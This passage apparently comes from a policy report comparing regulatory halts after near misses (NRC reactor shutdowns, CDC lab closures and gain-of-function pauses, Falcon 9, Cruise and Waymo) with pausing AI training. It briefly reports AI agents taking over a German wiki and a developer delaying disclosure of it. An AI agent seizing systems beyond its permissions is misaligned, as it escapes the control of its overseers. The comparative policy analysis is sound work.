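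The NRC treated affected plants differently depending on how extensively they had used the faulty method. About two dozen had used some form of it, half of them extensively. Many of those that had used it for only a few pipes kept running while they checked. The distinction was reasonable, though the NRC misjudged Maine Yankee, where it expected extensive use but found that the method had been used on only 19 lines of piping.

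Fifteen days after the shutdown orders, the accident at Three Mile Island partly melted a reactor core, yet some plants by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, ran for weeks afterwards. Senator Gary Hart asked about the contrast. The NRC replied that the earthquake error had seemed at least as dangerous, because a single event could both cause an accident and disable the safety systems, whereas Three Mile Island had required several failures in sequence. It added that operators at the similar plants were now alert to the danger. The answer was coherent, but the NRC was less confident in it than its wording suggests, since after a further review it had all the other Babcock & Wilcox plants shut down temporarily for modifications.

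### What the 1979 shutdowns cost

The shutdowns came during an oil crisis, and three of the utilities burned oil to replace the lost power. This cost them an extra $330,000 to $450,000 a day for each reactor, while Beaver Valley, which relied mainly on coal, paid about $160,000 a day. If each reactor stayed off until its order ended, the total for the four that had been running before the error was discovered was roughly $160 million. Devanney, in *without regard to economic and social*, a blog post attacking the decision, estimates the cost at $350 million or more, partly by counting the oil needed to replace all five reactors. Even the lower figure is large enough to support the complaint. Devanney would have kept the plants running and strengthened the pipe supports at the next planned outage if necessary.

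*Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979), a memo by the acting head of the NRC's policy office, reported that neither the staff nor the companies were comparing the risk of continued operation with the cost of the shutdown, partly because the effects of a severe earthquake were hard to predict. The NRC's lawyers also advised that it had no authority to consider broad economic factors such as oil imports. It could reject an expensive measure that added little safety, but only once the plant met the minimum standard. Burning more oil and coal also harms people's health, an argument raised again over the deaths attributed to closing reactors after Fukushima.

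The checks found less than the NRC had feared. At Surry 1 the owner reanalysed 63 sets of pipes. Nineteen needed physical changes, but only four needed stronger supports because of earthquake stresses. Most of the other changes corrected differences between the drawings and what builders had installed, or other errors in the original analysis. The NRC's *Order* let the reactor restart that August with most of the pipe supports outside the containment building still unchecked. The owner had 60 days to finish the analysis and had to shut the reactor down if even a slight earthquake occurred in the meantime.

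That final arrangement was close to what Devanney wanted for the whole period. But by August the NRC knew that the most important pipes were sound. In March it had seen preliminary results from only one plant, and several of those had exceeded the limits. A short shutdown was easier to justify than a long one, and how long the plants stayed shut depended mainly on how fast Stone & Webster could redo more than 200 computer runs.

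### Peach Bottom: operators asleep on duty, 1987

On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that operators were sleeping in the control room of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. A week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours and Unit 2, already stopped for refuelling, to stay shut. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says that operators had been doing this for at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and that managers either knew about it or should have known.

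No equipment had failed at Peach Bottom either. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The precursor method works poorly for this kind of problem. In the invented event tree, a sleeping crew might raise the probability on the last branch from 20% to nearly 100%, making core damage about five times as likely after a loss of power. But the crew would also be the last defence in many other kinds of accident.

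The NRC had tried lesser measures first. An inspector saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and the agency called in the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to discuss it. A year later the NRC criticised the plant's complacency and proposed another fine, after three earlier ones for violations involving staff errors. Those steps failed because the managers who should have corrected the problem were part of it. The shutdown order therefore required Philadelphia Electric to give the NRC a detailed plan for running the plant safely before the company could ask to restart it.

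In its first plan, in August 1987, the company blamed poor leadership, a shortage of newly trained operators, an outdated plant culture and slow corporate managers. The NRC stopped reviewing the plan in October. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it did so because the plan neither addressed the company's failure to find and correct its own problems nor showed how the proposed changes would remove the causes. Philadelphia Electric reorganised its management and wrote a revised plan, which the NRC accepted in October 1988. The agency then checked whether the changes were working, and its commissioners voted 3 to 0 in 1989 to allow a restart. They let the plant return to full power only in steps, under inspection.

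The two-year closure cost the company about $250 million, including replacement power, changes to the plant and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The NRC improvised some of its response. In 1989 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Nuclear Regulation* that the agency had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. Clear conditions set in advance might have shortened the closure, although it would still have taken time to show that people had changed how they worked.

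Sleeping staff did not always lead to a shutdown. After security guards at the same plant were caught napping two decades later, the NRC issued a white finding in 2008 but imposed no fine or reduction in power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts this with the 1987 case, in which operators slept as a deliberate practice that managers tolerated. That difference matters more than the number of people asleep, because a regulator cannot rely on managers to fix a fault they have been ignoring.

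### Davis-Besse: a draft order and a later date

The NRC came close to ordering the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down, then agreed to wait. In August 2001 it asked plants at high risk of cracks in the reactor lid to inspect for them by 31 December. The control rods pass through the lid in metal tubes called nozzles. If a crack ran around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could blow the nozzle out, causing a sudden loss of cooling water.

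Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to run the plant until 31 March 2002. It warned that an early shutdown could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. On 21 November, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order. Eight days later, the head of the NRC's reactor office accepted a shutdown date of 16 February instead, provided the company took extra precautions.

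During the inspection that followed, in early March 2002, workers found a cavity in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through the carbon steel, normally 165 mm thick. Only a stainless steel lining 6.35 mm thick still held in the pressure, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC later classed the plant's condition as a significant precursor. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

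The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The inspector general also accused the NRC of demanding absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the proper test was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance of safety. The head of the reactor office had told investigators that the draft order had no legal basis and that there was no intention of issuing it, although other officials, including the NRC's lawyers, had approved it.

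The chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for a unanimous commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), calling most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the original request had allowed plants to argue for a later date, that all the relevant experts had agreed that waiting until February posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Meserve denied that cost had outweighed safety and said the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. The commission conceded only that staff had not fully understood the extra precautions and had recorded their reasons late.

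Meserve was right that the staff could not be blamed for failing to consider a cavity they did not know about. But the same gap in their knowledge limited their risk estimate, which covered cracked nozzles and left out the greater danger from corrosion. Keeping to the December deadline would have exposed the corrosion about seven weeks sooner.

The inspector general's criticism about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. In 1979 the NRC told utilities that they had to prove their pipes were safe. In 2001 FirstEnergy did have to make a case for waiting, but the NRC staff ended up having to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. No regulator can win that argument, because one extra day always adds only a tiny risk, and a utility can repeat the argument every day.

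The delay was a smaller failure than not acting on the corrosion in earlier years. NRC inspectors found signs of it dating from at least 1998, and FirstEnergy had missed several chances to recognise it. GAO's report includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector was shown in 2000. A shutdown order in December 2001 would have prevented seven weeks of dangerous operation, but a proper inspection of the lid in 2000 could have prevented almost two years of it.

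Davis-Besse needed the NRC's permission to restart and remained shut until March 2004. NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002* describes the special panel that monitored the repairs and judged whether the plant was ready. FirstEnergy had to show that the safety systems would work as designed and that it had dealt with the management problems and weak safety culture behind the corrosion. The NRC also ordered the operators of similar reactors to carry out lid inspections, which it had only requested in 2001.

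## Pathogen laboratories closed after exposures that infected nobody

In 2014 the US government halted scientific research after a series of laboratory errors that made nobody ill. The halt is a closer precedent for pausing AI training than any aircraft grounding, because most of the halted work was research rather than a service the public used.

### Three discoveries in four weeks

On 5 June 2014 a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them so that colleagues could use them to test a faster way of identifying anthrax. The scientist worked in a laboratory at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment. The scientist spread some of the treated material on plates, saw nothing grow in 24 hours, and then moved the samples to BSL-2 laboratories, which have fewer protections.

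Anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill, but the method came from a team that used it on *Brucella*, a bacterium that forms none. The scientist planned to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a colleague found anthrax growing on one plate. In its internal review, CDC (2014) acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the error if the plates had gone into the steriliser.

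In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Frieden told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, then found that only about half of them could have been exposed. None became ill. In later tests, 24 hours in the chemicals killed all the ordinary anthrax cells and all but four of 50,000 spores. The samples that left the BSL-3 laboratory had been treated for that long, though the material on the plate had been treated for only ten minutes. The danger was therefore probably very small, but the day-long soak was unplanned and happened because the scientist was waiting for the plates.

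The second error happened on 17 January, when a CDC scientist handled a mild bird flu virus and the much more dangerous H5N1 in the same laboratory on the same morning. Working on them separately, with disinfection in between, would have taken at least 90 minutes. According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), entry and freezer records show the scientist took only 51 minutes, including a shower on the way out. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a meeting.

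In March CDC sent some of the mild virus, now contaminated with H5N1, to a poultry laboratory run by the US Department of Agriculture. Chickens there died when they should have survived, and on 23 May the laboratory told CDC that H5N1 contamination was the cause. The CDC team leader confirmed the finding that day but did not tell a superior for a month, believing that the incident did not count as a release because the virus had stayed in high containment. CDC's senior leaders learned of it on 9 July, 47 days after the poultry laboratory reported it.

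The flu error was less dangerous than it sounds, because every laboratory that used the sample had the containment that H5N1 requires. The slow reporting was a more serious problem, because another CDC team held the contaminated stock for at least a month without knowing what was in it.

The third discovery was at another agency. On 1 July, Food and Drug Administration staff found vials labelled "variola", the smallpox virus, in an unused part of a storage room, according to MLO's *CDC issues media statement on newly discovered smallpox specimens* (2014). The room was on the Maryland campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* noted that only two places in the world are supposed to hold smallpox. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s and were intact. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reported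 no sign that anyone had been exposed.

The anthrax error also followed a similar one in 2006, when the same CDC laboratory sent live anthrax to two other laboratories, believing it was dead. The laboratory responded by adding checks for DNA preparations, the material involved that time. The 2014 experiment extracted proteins, so the scientist assumed that the filtering step required for DNA was unnecessary. Frieden conceded that CDC had corrected individual errors over the years without dealing with the wider pattern.

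### Closures with conditions attached

CDC closed the anthrax laboratory on 16 June. Before the laboratory could resume work with dangerous pathogens, it had to assess its staff's skills, establish proven methods for killing the pathogens in every type of sample it produced, and resolve all findings from CDC's review and from Department of Agriculture inspectors. The outside inspectors were important because CDC, which helps regulate the country's high-containment laboratories, was investigating one of its own.

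In July CDC also closed the flu laboratory. On 11 July the agency stopped all biological material from leaving its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, most of which had done nothing wrong. Frieden promised to lift this ban one laboratory at a time.

The first exception came two weeks later, for a laboratory that kills tuberculosis bacteria with heat before sending them for genetic analysis. MLO's *Safety protocols in place, first CDC lab resumes transfer of inactivated materials* (2014) reported that laboratories supporting patient care had priority. Like each grounded 737-9, each laboratory could return to work as soon as it passed its own check. The ban still applied to other laboratories in mid-August, when CDC (2014) listed the repairs made so far.

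Stopping this work created a safety risk of its own. CDC could no longer send test materials to state laboratories that might need them in a biological or chemical emergency, though routine disease surveillance continued, according to AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014).

The repairs did not prevent another error of the same kind. In December 2014, CDC staff again moved material out of high containment when it might still have held live virus. The mistake may have exposed at least one technician to Ebola, according to an NBC News report carried by Avian Flu Diary's *CDC Reports Potential Ebola Exposure At Lab* (2014), but nobody was infected.

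### The funding pause of October 2014

On 17 October 2014 the government went further and paused new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that can cause severe lung disease. The US health department, HHS, said the pause covered any influenza virus, not only the most dangerous strains. The White House also asked scientists already funded to do such experiments to stop voluntarily.

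None of that summer's incidents had involved a gain-of-function experiment, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* said they had made the government reassess the balance of risk and benefit. The expected harm from an experiment is the chance of an escape multiplied by the damage an escape would do. The incidents suggested that even leading laboratories made more mistakes than officials had assumed, which raised the estimated chance of an escape. The potential damage varies enormously between pathogens. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the June error threatened dozens of people at most, whereas a flu virus altered to spread more easily could start a pandemic.

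That was a good reason to reexamine the experiments, but the incidents were weak evidence about how often the laboratories doing them made mistakes. The errors had occurred in government laboratories doing other work, and many of the laboratories doing the experiments were at universities.

The pause initially covered about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted about half of them. Officials could grant an exemption if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security.

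Virologists complained that the pause delayed work on surveillance and vaccines. Their case was strongest for MERS, which does not naturally infect ordinary laboratory mice. Researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice so they could test drugs and vaccines, but an adapted virus is by definition more harmful to a mammal. The exemptions covered some of this work, so the government in effect accepted that its first definition was too broad. The pause allowed tests of viruses found in nature unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous, but scientists could not always tell in advance. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement left many researchers unsure how to proceed.

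Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter control of these experiments, called the pause "really excellent news". Others who shared his concern thought the pause was too narrow because it covered only three kinds of virus, was voluntary for work already funded, and did not apply to privately funded laboratories.

### Three years to write a review procedure

The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, noted at the time that the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish the policy in 2015, but they did not finish it until December 2017.

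Getting scientific advice took only about half of that time. A federal advisory board on biosecurity made its recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department took until December to adopt rules based on that guidance. KAXE's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) described the three-year moratorium as unusual.

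Under the 2017 rules, NIH could not fund work likely to produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic until a group of experts in the health department had reviewed the proposal. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz considered the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of their assessment.

The government later decided that the rules covered too little. In May 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and a dispute over US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, the White House extended special review to more studies. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the final version was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus but was disappointed that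 the public would not get detailed information about the risky experiments.

### The suspension that began in 2025

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. His order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH said in June that it would end its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

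The suspension halted 40 projects, about twice as many as in 2014. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a measure against pandemics. Some of the halted projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve making a pathogen more dangerous. When the order came out, experts warned that its wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

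Officials took more than 14 months to write the new policy, although the order had given them 120 days. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The earlier rules required review of such work but did not ban it. Research that might produce one of these outcomes, but is not likely to, can still be funded after an independent body reviews it.

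The policy also requires scientists to stop an experiment immediately if it unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, even if nobody has been exposed or infected. They must notify the funding agency within 24 hours. However, institutions that fail to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years, which may encourage some scientists to interpret an ambiguous result generously.

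NIH announced the ban in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arguing that the prohibited research could significantly endanger American lives. The American Society for Microbiology replied that stopping such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead. Even Lipsitch was doubtful this time, warning in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials applied it.

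As in 2014, the suspended scientists could do little to end the suspension themselves. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspension would end once agencies had published their guidance and the review body existed. The guidance was due by 17 November 2026. In late November, more than 18 months after the order, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still listed the policy as pending and the flagged research as paused.

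A separate proposal, which NIH (2026) published in draft in August, deals more directly with the kind of error CDC made in 2014. It would extend NIH's biosafety guidelines, which now cover genetically engineered material, to natural pathogens that cause human disease. It would also require institutions to report any incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including potential exposures. NIH was still considering the draft in late November.

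### What the open-ended pause achieved

The 2014 pause gave the government time to study the risks and led to a review of the most dangerous proposals before NIH could fund them. It probably also prevented some risky experiments for three years. But it did not require any laboratory to become safer, and when it ended, officials still had not said what level of risk they would accept. That omission helps explain why the government replaced the rules in 2024 and again in 2026.

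The main weakness of the pause was the condition for ending it. A CDC laboratory could resume transfers by proving that its method killed the bacteria, and the first laboratory did so in two weeks. A university virologist with excellent containment had to wait for officials in Washington to agree on a policy, unless NIH granted an exemption, and those officials lost little by being late. OpenAI's second training pause in 2026 also had no end date, but its engineers could work on closing the gap that had caused it.

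## Falcon 9 rockets and Cruise robotaxis: halting a technology company's fleet

The virologists whose funding stopped in 2014 could do little to restart it. SpaceX had much more control over when its Falcon 9 rocket flew again after each of three halts between July and October 2024, none of which lasted longer than two weeks. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 and never ran a driverless taxi service again.

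The Falcon 9 failures hurt no one. The Cruise accident caused no deaths, but it seriously injured a pedestrian, so it was not a near miss.

### How a rocket returns to flight

The FAA licenses commercial launches in the United States to protect people who are not involved in them, a narrower purpose than it has when it certifies airliners. Since 2004 Congress has barred it from making rules for passengers' safety, according to the FAA's account of space oversight. A rocket can therefore fail completely without giving the agency a reason to ground the next one.

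The FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* lists nine events that count as a mishap, including a death or serious injury, debris landing outside the planned area, and failure to complete a launch as planned. A high risk of serious injury also counts, so a near miss can be a mishap.

After a mishap, the operator sends the FAA a preliminary report within five days and usually investigates the failure itself, following a plan the FAA approved in advance. The rocket can fly again once the operator has finished the investigation, the FAA has accepted its report, and the operator has carried out the corrective actions. The operator can also ask to fly while the investigation is still open, under what the FAA in 2024 called a public safety determination. To do so, it must have taken steps to prevent a repeat. It must also show either that the mishap did not endanger the public and further flights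 would not pose an unacceptable risk, or that it has dealt sufficiently with any danger.

The FAA gives launch companies a large role in judging their own failures. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) counted 50 mishaps in 433 launches from 2000 to early 2023, none of which killed or seriously injured a member of the public. The FAA had let the operator lead every investigation for which the agency was responsible. It had no criteria for deciding when that was appropriate, and in September 2025 GAO was still waiting for the FAA to set them.

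### Three halts in three months

On 11 July 2024 a Falcon 9 upper stage leaked liquid oxygen while carrying 20 of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The leak came from a cracked line to a pressure sensor, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 return to flight mission* (2024). Engine vibration had weakened the line, and the clamp that should have held it was loose. The leak chilled the engine, which was damaged when it restarted, and the satellites never reached their intended orbit.

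SpaceX removed the sensor, which duplicated others and had been added only for an earlier customer's mission. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said NASA had also looked at that change and seen no problem. SpaceX then rechecked other parts that it had approved partly because they resembled earlier hardware. Boeing's supplier had relied on a similar resemblance when it predicted how often the 787's batteries would fail.

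The August failure was much simpler. On its 23rd flight, a booster delivered its satellites, then caught fire and toppled over while landing on a ship at sea. CNN (2024) reported that SpaceX asked the next day to resume flights, and the FAA agreed a day later. On the day of the accident, a SpaceX vice-president said engineers were still looking for the root cause but called it "purely a recovery issue". An industry source told the trade publication SpaceNews that flights would probably be cleared quickly if a landing leg had broken, because the rocket uses its legs only for landing, whereas an engine fault might need more investigation.

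On 28 September an upper stage that had just launched NASA's Crew-9 astronauts misfired on its way down and landed in the Pacific outside the planned zone. SpaceX suspended flights itself, and the FAA required an investigation. The mission had succeeded, unlike the one in July, but this time the FAA did not clear regular flights until it had accepted SpaceX's findings. It made one exception, for the European asteroid probe Hera, because that rocket's upper stage would leave Earth's orbit and not return.

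| Failure in 2024 | Cleared to fly | Length of halt | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July: upper stage lost steering, satellites lost | 25 July | 14 days | Public safety determination |
| 28 August: booster destroyed on landing | 30 August | 2 days | Early return with the investigation open |
| 28 September: upper stage fell outside its zone | 11 October, except Hera on 7 October | 13 days | FAA accepted SpaceX's report |

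The halts took up 29 of the 92 days between the first failure and the final clearance. SpaceX had made 93 successful Falcon 9 launches that year by 11 October, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Approves Falcon 9 Return to Flight* (2024). That is about one every three days, so a two-week halt delayed four or five launches, a setback the company could absorb.

On 11 October the FAA closed all three investigations. SpaceNews reported that neither the agency nor SpaceX explained what had gone wrong in September or what SpaceX had changed. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether SpaceX should have caught the second upper-stage fault during its review of the first.

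### SpaceX's complaints about delay

SpaceX did complain loudly about the FAA in September 2024, but mainly about Starship, the much larger rocket it was developing. The agency had said it would not decide on Starship's fifth test flight until late November, two months later than SpaceX expected. According to The Washington Times (2024), SpaceX wrote that government paperwork for a launch now took longer than designing and building the hardware. When Falcon 9 returned to flight in July, SpaceX had thanked the FAA in a statement that ERPS's *Falcon 9 Returns to Flight* (2024) reproduces.

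The FAA also proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for two launches in 2023. SpaceX had used a control room and a propellant depot before the agency approved them, and had skipped a required readiness check. At a congressional hearing, the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, said SpaceX had launched "without a permit". SpaceNews pointed out that the company had licences for both launches but had broken their terms. Whitaker also said the depot had moved closer to the public, while SpaceX said it had moved further away. SpaceX had some reason to be annoyed, but it went too far in claiming that every statement Whitaker made was incorrect.

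The FAA usually says that the operator sets the pace of its own investigation, and the dates of the Falcon 9 halts mostly support this. In August the agency took one day to answer SpaceX's request. In the autumn SpaceX took six days to submit its report and the FAA took another seven to clear regular flights, so the agency was responsible for at most about half of that delay.

A stronger criticism is that the FAA can be too quick to let rockets fly again. Starship exploded in January 2025 and dropped debris that forced aircraft to divert. The FAA cleared it to fly again before the investigation was complete, which it had not done with Starship before, according to Flying's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight*. The next flight, in March, also exploded and scattered debris outside the closed airspace. For the flight after that, the FAA nearly doubled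 the hazard area for aircraft, Via Satellite (2025) reported. This would have been a sensible condition for the March flight, because a wider area reduces the danger to aircraft even if engineers have misunderstood the fault.

### The Cruise accident and the suspended permits

California had already restricted Cruise in August 2023. After one of the company's cars hit a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cut the number of driverless cars Cruise could run in San Francisco from 300 to 150, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

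On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise says its car could not have avoided the collision. But the software mistook the frontal impact for a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived.

Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for another 22 days. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds. Two were that the cars' performance made them unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The other two concerned unreasonable risk and the need for immediate action. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. The suspension had no end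 date, but the DMV listed the steps Cruise had to complete before applying for reinstatement.

Within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, including in states that had not ordered it to. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, so that a car would stay put in a similar case. A car recall is a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect and its remedy, and when the remedy is software, owners may not need to take the cars to a garage.

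### What Cruise had told the regulators

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out whether executives had misled officials. In a 195-page report published in January 2024, the firm found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, according to Welch's *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024).

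Electrek (2024) reported that Cruise said it had tried to show officials the full 45-second video of the accident, but that a poor internet connection let them see only part of it. Cruise had left them to notice the most important fact for themselves. The law firm did not accept the poor connection as an excuse, saying that playing a video did not relieve the company of its duty to tell regulators all the relevant facts.

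Cruise had paid for the report, and the later penalties were harsher on the company than the report was. In June 2024 California's utilities commission, which also regulates taxi services, approved a $112,500 settlement. In September the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), imposed a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

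The penalties came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise since 2016. On 10 December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then Cruise had returned to some cities with safety drivers in the cars.

### Why Falcon 9 came back and Cruise did not

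How soon each company could resume had surprisingly little to do with how well it understood the fault. Cruise knew within weeks how its software had misread the collision and had a remedy ready in November, but its permits stayed suspended. SpaceX got clearance to fly Falcon 9 again two days after the August landing, although one of its executives had just said the root cause was still unclear. SpaceX mainly had to show that the fault could not hurt anyone outside the launch.

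Much of the difference between the two cases therefore came from who was at risk. A Falcon 9 usually fails over the ocean or in orbit, inside an area that officials have cleared, whereas a robotaxi shares the street with pedestrians. The Hera launch is the best evidence, because almost everything else was the same. The FAA had not yet accepted SpaceX's explanation of the September fault, but it approved the one launch whose upper stage could not fall on anybody. Starship is evidence against this explanation, since the FAA let it fly early despite the danger to aircraft.

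Candour with regulators also mattered. Nothing suggests that SpaceX hid the Falcon 9 faults from the FAA, and NASA took part in the July data reviews. SpaceX had broken licence terms the year before, but it had already asked for them to be changed, so the FAA at least knew what the company wanted to do. The DMV could no longer trust what Cruise said about its own software, and a regulator that depends on an operator's data has little other evidence to use. Cruise might have lost its permits even with better disclosure, because the DMV also judged the cars unsafe. But better disclosure would probably have led to an earlier halt, which would have hurt Cruise in the short term, and made it easier for the company to resume operations.

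AI developers can keep quiet about an incident more easily than Cruise could. The Cruise accident happened on a public street, in front of witnesses, and left an injured woman in hospital. When an agent misbehaves in an internal test, often only the developer has the records. OpenAI's delay in disclosing its agents' takeover of a German wiki shows how long an incident can go undisclosed.

Cruise's suspension became permanent for financial reasons. The company was losing heavily and could not earn driverless fares while it was suspended. General Motors, rather than California, closed the business almost 14 months later, after deciding that the remaining work was not worth the cost. The halt probably contributed by giving competitors a year's lead, though a more patient parent company might have carried on. SpaceX, by contrast, was launching constantly, and the government also wanted Falcon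 9 flying again quickly because NASA needed it to bring home two astronauts who had gone up in Boeing's Starliner.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Since December 2025 it has issued several software recalls, most of them covering its whole driverless fleet, without taking that fleet off the road.

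The December recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on. Waymo had updated the software on 17 November and believed the new version outperformed human drivers in this situation. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after the company said it had made the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), because most of the known violations had come after it. NHTSA was also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in California.

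In spring 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that every affected car already had an interim software update when the recall began. Waymo could update them quickly because it owns all its cars. The update did not resolve the problem, and in May the company suspended all service in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio during severe weather. A day later it pulled its cars off freeways in four areas because of trouble with construction zones, according to SFist (2026).

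A recall for the construction problem followed in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or enter one at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reported that at least 13 cars had driven onto closed highways.

The problem recurred after Waymo returned to the freeways. Its cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway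 trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, although it had no permanent remedy for closed lanes.

These were near misses, since construction workers were present in some of the closed lanes, and California acted before anyone was hurt. It also banned the cars only where the known fault was dangerous. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, a complete halt would have moved many passengers into more dangerous cars. California could not have limited a ban on Cruise's cars in the same way, because a pedestrian can end up under a car on any street.

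Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its evaluations was a similar restriction, and a developer could also remove a tool from a model that customers use. Such restrictions work only if the fault is confined to the restricted setting or tool. Waymo's freeway ban, for example, does not address faults around school buses, which its cars still meet on ordinary streets.

The conditions for ending a partial halt matter as much as they do for a full one. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrective actions followed similar events in May, before the November incidents. California now requires Waymo to show that its new repair works before the cars return to the state's freeways.

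## What an incident without deaths says about the chance of a disaster

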